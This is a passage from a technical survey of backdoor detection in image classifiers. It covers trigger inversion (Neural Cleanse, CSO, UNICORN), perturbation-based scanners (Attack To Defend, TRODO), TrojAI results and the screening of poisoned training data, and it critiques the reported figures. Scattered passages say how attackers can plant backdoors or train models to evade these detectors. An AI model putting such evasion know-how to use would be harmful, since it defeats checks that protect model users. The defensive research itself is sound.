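The first term rewards a high probability for the target class $t$, and the second, weighted by $\beta$, rewards activations that point along the backdoor direction. They call the results alternative triggers because these perturbations look nothing like the planted trigger but are meant to activate the same backdoor.

With perturbations limited to 32/255, the guided attack succeeded on 99.8% of images for the BadNets model on CIFAR-10, and plain targeted PGD succeeded on 99.9%. Across all 12 combinations of dataset and trigger tested on a ResNet-18, the guided attack never had a higher success rate than plain PGD. Its perturbations were better aligned with the backdoor direction, but the attack rewards that alignment. The result therefore shows that adversarial perturbations can work through the backdoor, but not how often an ordinary search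 finds ones that do.

### Attack To Defend

Fares and Nandakumar (2024), in *Attack To Defend*, built a detector that ignores where perturbed images go and measures how much accuracy the model loses. It needs only the suspect model's predicted classes and a small clean dataset. The analyst creates the perturbations on a separate reference model:

1. Train the reference model on the clean images. Fares and Nandakumar used 2% of the training set, which is 1,000 images for CIFAR-10.
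2. Run PGD on the reference model with increasing limits, and keep the smallest limit at which it loses at least 99% of its accuracy.
3. Give the suspect model the clean images and the perturbed ones, and compute its sensitivity:

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{perturbed}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy. A model that correctly classifies 94% of clean images and 30% of perturbed ones has a sensitivity of $(94-30)/94=0.68$. Fares and Nandakumar found that a threshold between 0.6 and 0.7 usually worked, so whether this model is classed as backdoored would depend on the exact threshold.

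The tests covered 50 clean models per dataset and 20 to 50 backdoored models per attack. On CIFAR-10, the new detector's accuracy ranged from 86.6% for Blended to 100% for WaNet and two other attacks with invisible triggers, while Neural Cleanse's ranged from 50% to 90%. On traffic signs, the new detector's accuracy was at least 95% for every attack. It worked about as well when the reference and suspect models had different convolutional architectures, but the tests did not include vision transformers. The recommended minimum is 100 perturbed images.

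The reported accuracies may be too optimistic. Fares and Nandakumar chose the threshold that gave the fewest false alarms, which an analyst with one unlabelled model can't do. For input-dependent triggers on CIFAR-10, they report 90% detection with no false alarms but an AUROC of 0.862. Both figures can't come from the same set of scores, because that detection rate would require an AUROC of at least 0.9. They may have set a new threshold for each run but pooled the runs to calculate the AUROC. Their backdoored models also had high poisoning rates, between 5% and 50%.

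To find out why the method works, researchers compared neurons in models with a patch trigger. For each image, they listed the 10,000 neurons that changed most after adding the trigger and the 10,000 that changed most after an adversarial attack. They then divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. If the lists share 4,000 neurons, for example, the overlap is $4{,}000/16{,}000=0.25$. The overlap tended to be higher in backdoored models than in clean ones, though the size of the gap depended on the architecture and the attack.

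Unlike the others, this experiment has a clean control. It found a link for patches, whereas the cosine measurements on transformers showed none. The two measurements aren't directly comparable, because an overlap counts neurons that change in either direction, while a cosine depends on the direction of the change. The architectures and poisoning rates also differ.

High sensitivity has other causes. Training without a weight penalty, for example, thins the decision boundary, so an unusual but clean model could raise a false alarm. An attacker could also lower a backdoored model's sensitivity through adversarial training. When Fares and Nandakumar tried to train a model that was both backdoored and robust, the backdoor's success rate fell sharply, and they concluded that an attacker can't have both. That seems too strong for large triggers, because training a model to ignore changes of up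 to 8/255 doesn't obviously stop it from responding to a white patch.

### TRODO

Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2024) designed TRODO, the detector in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, with adversarially trained backdoored models in mind. TRODO starts from images that belong to none of the model's classes. They argue that backdoor training leaves blind spots, regions far from normal images where the model is still confident. A small perturbation should then be able to make a backdoored model confident about an image outside its classes.

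With a few clean images available, TRODO distorts each one with three heavy transformations in random order until it no longer shows a recognisable member of its class. Without clean images, it distorts pictures from Tiny-ImageNet instead. PGD then searches for a perturbation $\delta_i$, within an L2 limit, that raises the model's highest class probability. The detector's score is the average rise:

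$$S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\max_k p_k(x_i+\delta_i)-\max_k p_k(x_i)\Big)$$

To set the limit on perturbation size, the analyst trains a clean surrogate model and finds the smallest size that raises its average highest probability to 0.5. If there are ten classes and this probability starts near 0.1, the surrogate scores about 0.4. A suspect model whose average rises from 0.1 to 0.85 scores 0.75 and looks suspicious. Because the score isn't tied to a particular class, TRODO can also detect all-to-all backdoors, which send each class to a different target. Unlike Attack To Defend, TRODO needs the suspect model's weights.

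Mirzaei and colleagues set the detection threshold so that the highest of 50 scores from the surrogate should stay below it 95% of the time. These scores come from different images in one clean model, so they don't measure how much clean models differ from one another. An analyst would need to know that to estimate the false alarm rate.

For each combination of five datasets and two kinds of backdoor (one target class or all-to-all), they tested 160 clean models and 160 backdoored ones, with 20 models for each of eight attacks. The table shows average accuracy for ResNet-18 models:

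| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One target class, some clean images | 90.7% | 87.3% |
| One target class, no clean images | 79.4% | 77.0% |
| All-to-all, some clean images | 87.5% | 86.1% |
| All-to-all, no clean images | 79.2% | 78.8% |

For backdoors with one target class, MM-BD was the best competing method on ordinarily trained models, scoring 79.3%, but it dropped to 62.1% on adversarially trained ones. Some of the other comparisons look odd. For example, Neural Cleanse scored 23.1% on all-to-all backdoors, although a detector that called every model clean would get 50%. This suggests a problem with how Neural Cleanse was run or scored.

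The results were weaker on TrojAI, a public benchmark from IARPA, a US government research agency. TRODO scored between 77% and 86% in the five earliest rounds, and an older method, K-Arm, did better in three of them. In Round 11, TRODO scored 61.3%, not far above guessing.

TRODO is also sensitive to its settings. On CIFAR-10 models, accuracy was 91.0% with the standard surrogate probability of 0.5, but 85.6% with 0.4 and 81.0% with 0.6. On four of the five datasets, the standard value was the best of the seven tested, so the main results may partly reflect a lucky choice. Accuracy also depends on the source of the images. For CIFAR-10 models, it was 96.8% with images from STL-10, a similar set of photographs, and 78.7% with pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

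An attacker who knows about TRODO can train the model so that perturbing meaningless images changes its output less. Such training lowered detection accuracy from 90.7% to 87.1% for backdoors with one target class and from 87.5% to 75.9% for all-to-all backdoors. Mirzaei and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy to the random distortions, which make it harder for the attacker to prepare the model for the exact images the analyst will use.

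## Finding a trigger by searching for one perturbation that works on many inputs

Perturbing images one at a time gives mixed evidence about backdoors because nearly every image has an adversarial example, even in a network without a backdoor. A trigger has to send images from many classes to the same class with one pattern, which is harder. Trigger inversion looks for such a pattern by running a targeted search for a universal perturbation once for each class. The analyst then checks whether one class was much easier to reach than the rest.

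*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) uses an especially plain form of this search on versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text labels. For each candidate class $t$ it solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[z_t(x_i+\delta)-\max_{k\neq t}z_k(x_i+\delta)\Big],\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le \frac{4}{255}$$

The term in brackets is the lead of class $t$ over its strongest competitor on image $x_i$. The images don't need labels and don't have to belong to the model's classes.

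A limit of 4/255 suits a faint pattern spread over the whole image, but it rules out a white patch. Finding patches requires a different description of the trigger.

### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, describe a trigger by a pattern of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how much of the pattern shows at each pixel:

$$A(x)=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta$$

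The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the image, and where it is 0, the image is unchanged. For a mask value of 0.25, an image value of 0.4 and a pattern value of 1, the result is $0.75\times0.4+0.25\times1=0.55$. Each mask value applies to all three colours of a pixel, so a mask that is 1 on a 3-by-3 patch and 0 elsewhere has an L1 norm of 9.

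For a candidate class $t$, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n-\log p_t\big(A(x_i)\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

The first term is small when the pattern sends the images to class $t$. The second penalises the size of the mask, and an L1 penalty tends to push most mask values to zero, which favours a compact patch over a thin haze. The program adjusts $\lambda$ as it runs so that the pattern keeps sending more than 99% of the images to $t$. The whole procedure is:

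1. Pick a class and take clean images from the other classes.
2. Minimise the objective by gradient descent and record the L1 size of the mask.
3. Repeat for every class.
4. Look for a class whose mask is far smaller than the rest.

If a planted trigger sends every image to the target class, the smallest pattern that does so is by definition no larger than the trigger, though a real search may not find it. Wang and colleagues then assume that sending every image to any clean class takes a much larger pattern. This assumption is empirical, and many of the method's failures occur when it is false.

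### The outlier rule

To decide whether a mask is unusually small, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation. Let $s_k$ be the mask size for class $k$ and $\tilde s$ the median of all the sizes. The anomaly index is

$$a_k=\frac{|s_k-\tilde s|}{1.4826\times\operatorname{median}_j|s_j-\tilde s|}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The rule flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

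Suppose the ten mask sizes are 95, 102, 88, 110, 97, 105, 92, 99, 101 and 22. The median is 98. The distances from it are 3, 4, 10, 12, 1, 7, 6, 1, 3 and 76, and their median is 5, which becomes 7.4 after scaling. The last class has an index of about 10.3, far above the threshold. Its ordinary standard score would be only $-2.9$, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation but hardly affects the median.

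If the mask of 88 were 80 instead, the median and the scaled deviation would stay the same, but that clean class would have an index of $18/7.4$, or about 2.4, and the rule would flag it too. The other clean classes lie so close together that a mask only 15% below the median is enough for a false alarm. The analyst should also look at the raw sizes, since a mask of 22 is less than a quarter of the median, while 80 is more than four fifths of it.

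False alarms also become more likely with more classes. In a normal distribution, 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. At that rate, the rule would flag at least one class in 21% of clean models with ten classes and in 63% of those with 43. The rule also depends on most classes being clean. If every class is the backdoor's target for inputs from some other class, there may be no outlier among the masks.

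### What the reconstructed triggers look like

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts, which recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All the backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3 and all the clean ones were below 2. In a backdoored face recogniser with 1,283 classes, the rule flagged the target class and 23 clean ones. A normal distribution would have produced about 29 false alarms, so 23 is no surprise with a threshold of 2. (The clean version of that model produced none, so its mask sizes can't have been normally distributed.)

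The reconstructed masks were always smaller than the planted ones:

| Model | Planted trigger, L1 size of mask | Reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube faces | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig faces | 576 | 171 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 3,481 | 311 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 3,598 | 574 |

In the four models with BadNets backdoors, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same corner as the planted white square, though often with the wrong colours or missing pixels. In the two Trojan models, it appeared somewhere else and looked different from the planted trigger. All six reconstructions still made the models classify more than 97.5% of images as the target class. The two from the Trojan models are alternative triggers, and would mislead an analyst who expected to recover the attacker's actual pattern.

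Wang and colleagues argue that the reconstructed trigger uses the same backdoor as the planted one because both activate the same neurons. In the Trojan Square model, the neurons most relevant to the backdoor had an average activation of 2.1 on clean images, 17.1 with the planted trigger and 8.1 with the reconstructed one. But these neurons are in the second-to-last layer, so they may respond to both triggers only because both lead to the same prediction. A universal perturbation towards the same class in a clean model would have been a useful control.

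Running one optimisation per class is slow. The face recogniser with 1,283 classes took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, and the larger Trojan models could take up to 17 days. Stopping the searches early and finishing only those for the 100 most promising classes and 100 random ones cut the face recogniser's time from 5.2 hours to 1.3 and the false alarms from 23 to 9.

K-Arm refines this idea by repeatedly picking one class and optimising its pattern a little further. It favours classes whose masks are small or shrinking fast, with some randomness so that no class is permanently excluded. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), K-Arm cuts scanning time by 62% to 99%. In one of the report's examples, the target class's mask stayed larger than many others until the fifth round of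 optimisation, so a shortlist based on the first round could have missed that class.

### Small universal patterns in clean models

A clean class can have a small mask because it has a compact, distinctive feature. If a network recognises a traffic sign mainly by a small symbol, pasting that symbol onto other signs may be enough to change their predicted class. In *Universal Soldier* (2023), inversion on a small MNIST network with a BadNets backdoor tended to produce the trigger for the target class and features unique to the digit for clean classes. The test therefore depends on whether the trigger is more compact than the most compact natural feature of any class.

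A perturbation that works on many inputs isn't always a planted trigger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a very small patch that works like one in VGG16, an older convolutional network, although nobody had poisoned the model. Object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture, have the same problem. According to Reese and colleagues, adversarial patches in clean detectors can succeed more than half the time, while reconstructions of planted triggers often reach only 50% to 70%. An analyst therefore can't use a success rate in that range to determine whether a pattern was planted.

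The tool Ex-Ray is meant to distinguish natural patterns from planted ones by comparing neurons. Suppose inversion has found a pattern that makes a network classify cat images as dogs. Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest set of neurons that separates the two classes, so that replacing a cat image's activations at those neurons with a dog image's makes the network output "dog", and the opposite replacement makes it output "cat". It then finds the set that separates ordinary cat images from cat images with the pattern. If the two sets overlap heavily, the pattern consists of ordinary dog features and is probably natural. Reese and colleagues report that Ex-Ray improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25% and that of another scanner, ABS, by 17% to 41%.

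The evidence on adversarial training is harder to interpret. Reese and colleagues say that natural triggers are common in models trained without it. But they also found that clean models misjudged as backdoored by at least half of the competing teams tended to have had stronger adversarial training than other clean models, though not in every round. These misjudged models made up 1% to 14% of all clean models in the image classification rounds. The two findings may be compatible, because the second covers mistakes by every kind of detector, including those that don't use inversion. Nobody established that the misjudged models contained natural triggers.

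An analyst who has a clean model for the same task can also try the reconstructed pattern on it. If the pattern works there too, it probably relies on features that both models learned from ordinary images. If it fails, that suggests a backdoor but doesn't prove one, since adversarial patterns don't always transfer even between clean models.

### Class Subspace Orthogonalization

Inversion can use only a class's own features when it aims at a clean class, but it can also use the trigger when it aims at the target class. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) therefore penalises the search for using a class's own features, which should make clean classes hard to reach while the target class stays easy.

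Suppose a detector for a linear classifier rates each class by the highest score that any input of length 1 can achieve, which equals the length of the class's weight vector. A clean class has weights $(5,0,0)$. The target class has weights $(0,3,2)$, where the 3 comes from its clean images and the 2 from the trigger. Their highest scores are 5 and $\sqrt{13}\approx3.6$, so the clean class looks more suspicious. If the detector allows only inputs perpendicular to the clean images of the class it is testing, the clean class's highest score falls to 0 and the target's to 2. Yang and colleagues show that clean classes score 0 and the target scores above 0 in any linear classifier where each clean class's weights are a weighted sum of its training images and the trigger adds a component that is not a weighted sum of the target's clean images.

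In a deep network, they first learn which activations matter for each class. For class $t$, they look for a mask $v_t$ over the activations of the last convolutional layer. The activations it keeps should be enough for the network to recognise the class, and the remaining ones should not. Ten clean images per class are enough for this. They then add a penalty to the detector's objective, multiplied by a weight:

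$$C_t(x')=\frac1{n_t}\sum_{j=1}^{n_t}\max\Big(0,\ \cos\big(a(x'),\,v_t\odot a(x_j)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x'$ is an image with the candidate trigger, the $x_j$ are the $n_t$ clean images of class $t$, and $a$ gives the activations. The penalty is high when the candidate trigger gives an image features similar to those of the class's clean images. In Neural Cleanse, the penalty is added to the objective as a third term, and a class is still judged suspicious by the size of its pixel mask.

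Yang and colleagues also added the penalty to MM-BD, which doesn't reconstruct a trigger. It searches for any input that maximizes the gap between a class's score and the next-highest score, on the theory that a backdoored model is overconfident about its target class.

They used poisoning rates close to the lowest at which each attack still worked, which makes detection harder than in most published tests. For each attack they trained ten backdoored models, compared them with ten clean ones, and ran every detector five times on each model. A detector had to name the right target class to get credit for a backdoored model. The table gives the percentage of correct results for attacks that send all classes to one target:

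| Dataset and attack (poisoning rate) | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse with CSO | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean models | 72 | 70 | 86 | 96 |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets (0.1%) | 90 | 100 | 82 | 92 |
| CIFAR-10, faint patch (5%) | 82 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet (5%) | 26 | 54 | 90 | 88 |
| CIFAR-10, input-dependent (5%) | 44 | 74 | 76 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label (5%) | 0 | 4 | 30 | 76 |
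| CIFAR-10, BPP (1%) | 0 | 18 | 0 | 36 |
| Traffic signs, clean models | 62 | 74 | 76 | 86 |
| Traffic signs, BadNets (0.1%) | 72 | 82 | 52 | 78 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (40 classes), clean models | 10 | 28 | 78 | 88 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, BadNets (1%) | 100 | 100 | 96 | 98 |

CSO improves detection for most attacks, sometimes by a lot. The evidence that it reduces false alarms is weaker. Repeated runs on one model aren't independent, and with only ten clean models, a single model could account for a rise from 86% to 96%. On CIFAR-10, CSO didn't reduce Neural Cleanse's false alarms. The 28% rate there is not far from the 21% that the outlier rule would produce by chance. On Tiny-ImageNet, chance would produce about 60%, but Neural Cleanse flagged 90% of clean models without CSO and 72% with it, so an alarm there was almost no evidence of a backdoor.

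CSO assumes that the trigger doesn't resemble the target class inside the network. Yang and colleagues checked this using the same kind of cosine similarity as the penalty. On CIFAR-10, images from other classes had an average similarity to the target class of 0.39 in the BadNets models, and adding the trigger lowered it to 0.32. In the BPP models, the trigger raised it from 0.26 to 0.63, close to the 0.73 that real images of the target class had with one another. The penalty therefore suppresses much of the BPP trigger along with the class's own features, which may be why BPP was so hard to detect. But MM-BD with CSO still detected at least 90% of the backdoors when Yang and colleagues made triggers out of pieces of a dog's face, with "dog" as the target class, so resemblance alone doesn't defeat the method.

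*CSO-LLM* (2026) adapts the idea to language models, where the search excludes words typical of the candidate class.

### Triggers that work on only some classes

Inversion also assumes that one pattern works on images from every class, but an attacker may want the trigger to affect only one source class. Yang and colleagues tested such backdoors on CIFAR-10 and measured how often the trigger worked on other classes by accident. These results are for Neural Cleanse without CSO:

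| Backdoor with one source class | Success on classes the attacker didn't intend | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 54% | 94% |
| Single pixel | 36% | 78% |
| Single pixel, stricter version | 4% | 10% |
| WaNet | 4% | 0% |
| BPP | 3% | 0% |

Neural Cleanse worked well mainly when the attack affected more images than intended. But it also detected, for example, 48% of the faint-patch backdoors that affected only 6% of other images.

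A method named PT-RED gets around this by searching for a separate perturbation for each pair of source and target classes. It found 84% of the stricter single-pixel backdoors but only 10% of the BadNets ones, probably because it adds a small perturbation to the image, whereas a patch replaces pixels. Checking pairs also takes longer, since 10 classes have 90 ordered pairs and 43 classes have 1,806. MM-BD with CSO found 94% of the stricter single-pixel backdoors without trying pairs.

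### From pixels to features

A mask and a pattern can't represent WaNet's distortions or BPP's reduced colours. Inversion may still find an alternative trigger in a model with one of these backdoors, but that trigger isn't guaranteed to be small. Newer methods don't assume that the attacker replaced some pixels, and they use the network's internal activations to guide the search.

*UNICORN* (2023) is based on the observation that many triggers replace part of an image once the image is in a suitable form. For a trigger made of fine waves, that form might be a list of frequencies. UNICORN therefore learns a function that converts the image, together with a mask and pattern to apply after conversion. The result is converted back into pixels before it is given to the suspect model. Constraints on the model's activations steer the search towards activations that the backdoor has compromised.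 UNICORN uses ten clean images per class by default. According to Reese and colleagues, its reconstructed triggers had an average success rate of 95.6% across eight attacks.

BTI-DBF, which Xu and colleagues published in 2024, reverses the order of work. It first finds the activations that the model needs to classify clean images, since an analyst with clean images can identify these without knowing anything about the trigger. It then trains a small network to alter images so that the other activations change while the useful ones stay the same. Unlike CSO, it uses one mask for all classes. (There are also methods that perturb neurons directly, mostly as a step towards repairing the model.)

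Letting the search transform the image in many ways helps it find some triggers. In tests by Yang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, UNICORN detected 56% of WaNet backdoors, 74% of clean-label ones and 40% of BPP ones, compared with 26%, 0% and 0% for Neural Cleanse. But it correctly classified only 52% of clean models. The tests counted a model as backdoored if UNICORN found a pattern with a success rate above 90% for any class. Clean models have universal perturbations too, and a search with more freedom is more likely to find one.

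The original version of BTI-DBF always names a target class, so Yang and colleagues added a threshold to let it classify models as clean. Even then, it flagged every clean model on CIFAR-10. It named the right target class for 72% of BadNets models and 100% of those with a single-pixel trigger. It can therefore help an analyst find the target of a known backdoor, but not determine whether a model has one. A stricter threshold raised the share of clean models it correctly classified to 40% but lowered its BadNets detection rate to 12%.

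Both methods did much better in their original papers, which used higher poisoning rates. For BadNets at a 5% poisoning rate, those papers reported detection rates of 95% for UNICORN and 100% for BTI-DBF. At 0.1%, Yang and colleagues measured 54% and 72%, even though the trigger still succeeded on 99.9% of images. Evidently, a trigger that almost always works can leave a much weaker signal for inversion when only 50 training images contain it.

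### Results from TrojAI

In TrojAI, research teams submitted detectors that ran on models they had never seen, about half of them backdoored in many rounds. Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. They list scores for 17, of which five involved image classification and two object detection. These are the AUROC scores on images for three groups of teams:

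| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |

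Scores around 0.9 on unseen models are better evidence than most papers offer, since nobody could tune a detector on the test models directly. But the list covers rounds in which inversion worked, and the teams could practise on many labelled models of the same kind. SRI's method, TopoTrigger, passes features of the reconstructed triggers, such as their shape and colour, to a classifier trained on known clean and backdoored models. Its accuracy rose by about ten points for every tenfold increase in the number of training models. Someone with a single suspect model and no such collection of labelled models will probably get worse results.

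The teams also had to give a probability that each model was backdoored, which the organisers scored by cross-entropy, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.69. Purdue scored between 0.17 and 0.34 in the rounds above. Indiana scored 6.19 in August 2020. Its AUROC was above chance, so its ranking of the models was somewhat useful, but it was confidently wrong about many of them and its probabilities would have misled an analyst.

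Search time can grow quickly in object detection, where the scanner has to search over which object to alter, which class to turn it into and where to put the trigger. Older scanners such as Neural Cleanse took about 50 hours per model on average, while the rules allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, from the Purdue group, cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising classes and locations early and restricting the trigger to a polygon. Across 594 models from both object detection rounds, it was 94% accurate, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

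Reese and colleagues write that inversion takes a lot of computing and tuning, assumes that the trigger is consistent and small in the network's features, and works poorly when several triggers lead to the same class or when a trigger looks like ordinary data. They still call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew larger.

### Larger triggers and triggers that resist inversion

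Neural Cleanse can only detect a trigger whose mask is smaller than those of the clean classes. In the ten-class example, the cutoff is about 83. Neural Cleanse would easily flag a 7-by-7 patch, which has a mask of 49, but a 10-by-10 patch has a mask of 100, which wouldn't stand out from those of the clean classes. In practice, the method does a little better than this, because the model may respond to just part of the trigger. On the PubFig faces, the search reduced a mask of 576 to 171, which was small enough to detect.

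Inversion misses some triggers even when they are small. One TrojAI team showed, through theory and experiments, that a backdoor can evade gradient-based inversion while remaining just as effective. There are also proofs that certain backdoors are undetectable under particular assumptions. If inversion finds nothing, the analyst should try methods that don't depend on gradients, such as maps of the decision regions.

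Checking incoming images is another option. TRIM, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) introduced in *Beyond Small Patches*, needs only the model's predictions. It divides an image into regions, fills in one region at a time with plausible content and checks whether the prediction changes. It then fills in all the regions where this changed the prediction and classifies the image again. To avoid erasing the main object, it skips regions that cover more than a quarter of the image.

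On CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the BadNets success rate to 0.55% for 7-by-7 triggers and 3.30% for 3-by-3 ones. The larger patch is presumably easier to separate from its surroundings, though it still covers less than 5% of the image. TRIM also reduced the success rate of triggers scattered over several places from 88.2% to 2.0%. It was least effective against input-dependent triggers, whose success rate fell from 98.1% to 16.3%.

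Two of the results are odd. TRIM lowered the success rate of Blended triggers from 100% to 6.1%, although these triggers are mixed into the whole image and leave no separate region to remove. In the 7-by-7 BadNets test, TRIM raised clean accuracy from 82.3% to 87.2%, and it is not obvious how filling in parts of clean images would make them easier to classify.

TRIM also can't replace inversion, because it needs an image that already contains the trigger. An analyst who has such an image could narrow the search by using the regions TRIM flags as a starting mask for inversion, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy didn't test this.

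## Training on data that may be poisoned

An analyst who has the training set can drop the images that look poisoned and train a new model on the rest, using either ordinary or adversarial training. The choice of training method is linked to the screening because adversarial training works best against the faint triggers that screening misses, but doesn't stop most of the triggers that are easy to screen out.

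### Why triggered images often lie far from the boundary

A backdoor brings the target class's boundary closer to clean images, but an image with the trigger can end up deep inside the target class. In the tilted classifier with weights $(1,10)$, the clean input $(2,0)$ lies 0.2 from the boundary, and the trigger of length 0.3 used earlier takes it only 0.1 past the boundary. A trigger of length 1 lowers the score from 2 to $-8$ and puts the input 0.8 past the boundary, four times the clean input's distance from it. So a triggered image is hard to push back across the boundary only if the trigger moves it much farther than is needed to cross.

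In trained networks, a poisoned image often stays in the target class despite a small adversarial perturbation. All the poisoned images share one pattern and one label, which makes them easy to fit, and training keeps increasing the margin by which the target class outscores the others on them. A visible patch is also hard to erase with a small perturbation. Changing every colour value by 2/255 dims a white patch by less than 1%, so the perturbation has to counteract the trigger by changing the rest of the image.

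Rajabi, Niu and colleagues (2023), in *MDTD*, checked this with the smoothing radius, which uses random noise to estimate an image's distance to the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the average radius was 0.015 for 200 clean images, 0.308 for images with a Blended trigger and 0.875 for images with a white square. Images with three other triggers all averaged 0.893 with almost no spread, so they had probably reached the largest radius that the number of noisy copies allowed. The only exception in the datasets they measured was on traffic signs, where images with an invisible trigger had a smaller average radius (0.239) than clean ones (0.308).

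### Measuring each image and choosing a cut-off

To screen a training set this way, the analyst does the following:

1. Train a model normally on the whole suspect dataset. (Adversarial training would move clean images away from the boundary too.)
2. For each image, search for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction and record its length. If every step of the search has the same size, the number of steps is a rougher version of the same measurement.
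3. Choose a cut-off and treat the images beyond it as poisoned.
4. Drop those images or correct their labels, then train again.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *BURN*, use a fast search for the second step. (This is the group behind Model X-ray.) If the model predicts class $c$, the search estimates the distance to every other class $k$ as

$$d_k(x)=\frac{z_c(x)-z_k(x)}{\|\nabla z_c(x)-\nabla z_k(x)\|_2}$$

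and steps towards the class with the smallest value, repeating until the prediction changes. Suppose $c$ leads one class by 3 points and another by 6, and the gradient differences have lengths 3 and 10. The estimated distances are 1 and 0.6, so the search heads for the second class even though its score is lower.

They measured 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images per attack, at a poisoning rate of 10%. The last column gives the CIFAR-100 AUROC for telling clean and poisoned images apart by distance alone.

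| Images | Distance, CIFAR-10 | Distance, CIFAR-100 | Distance, Tiny-ImageNet | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.47 | – |
| BadNets | 1.12 | 0.80 | 2.42 | 0.926 |
| Blended | 1.23 | 0.91 | 3.39 | 0.930 |
| Input-dependent | 1.05 | 0.88 | 1.91 | 0.939 |
| Clean-label | 2.15 | 3.69 | 4.81 | 1.000 |
| Low-frequency pattern | 1.31 | 0.69 | 3.13 | 0.905 |
| SSBA | 0.86 | 0.63 | 3.92 | 0.799 |
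| TrojanNN | 2.81 | 2.65 | 4.59 | 0.998 |

Poisoned images were farther from the boundary on average in all 21 cases, but an average gives little information about how much the distances of clean and poisoned images overlap. The AUROC for SSBA means that a random clean image is farther from the boundary than a random poisoned one about one time in five.

MDTD sets its cut-off using clean images that the analyst trusts, 500 of them in the experiments. If their distances have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it flags an image at distance $d$ when

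$$|d-\mu|>\alpha\sigma,\qquad \alpha=\sqrt2\,\operatorname{erfc}^{-1}(\gamma)$$

where $\gamma$ is the false alarm rate the analyst will accept and $\operatorname{erfc}^{-1}$ is the inverse of the complementary error function. For $\gamma=5\%$, $\alpha$ is 1.96. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the rule flags images beyond 0.89 and also those closer than 0.11. It assumes that clean distances follow a normal distribution.

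For 30 clean images or fewer, Rajabi and colleagues use a different formula, $\alpha=T\mu/(\sigma\sqrt N)$, where $N$ is the number of images and $T$ comes from the t-distribution. This looks like a mistake, because with 20 images whose mean equals their standard deviation, it puts the cut-off at 0.47 standard deviations, which would flag about 64% of clean images. The usual formula for judging one new value, $T\sqrt{1+1/N}$, puts the cut-off at 2.14 standard deviations.

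### How well MDTD separates the images

Rajabi and colleagues designed MDTD to check inputs to a finished model, but the measurement is the same as for a training set. They score it by the harmonic mean of two shares, the triggered images it catches and the clean images it lets through. These are the scores when the distance comes from an iterative gradient search:

| Dataset | White square | Blended | Coffee mug | Trojan square | Trojan watermark | Invisible |
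|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Traffic signs | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| SVHN | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Flowers102 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

At least one of four competing detectors beat all three versions of MDTD in 10 of the 30 combinations of dataset and trigger, including every trigger on SVHN. The MDTD paper, however, says that MDTD had the highest score in almost all cases. The winner in those 10 combinations was usually a detector that looks for unusual frequencies in the image. That detector scored 0.99 on SVHN and 0 on the flowers, so MDTD is at least more consistent.

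The near-total failure on white squares in Flowers102 may have occurred because many of the flowers are white. A network that has to distinguish white petals from white squares can't rely on the square as heavily. The average smoothing radius for these images was only 0.189.

A detector can score well enough for checking inputs but not for cleaning a training set. A detector with a score of 0.77 might pass 95% of clean images and catch 65% of triggered ones. If 500 of CIFAR-10's training images were poisoned, it would miss 175, and the BadNets models in the previous section had a working backdoor after training on 50 poisoned images. False alarms matter much less here, since losing 5% of the clean images barely affects the new model.

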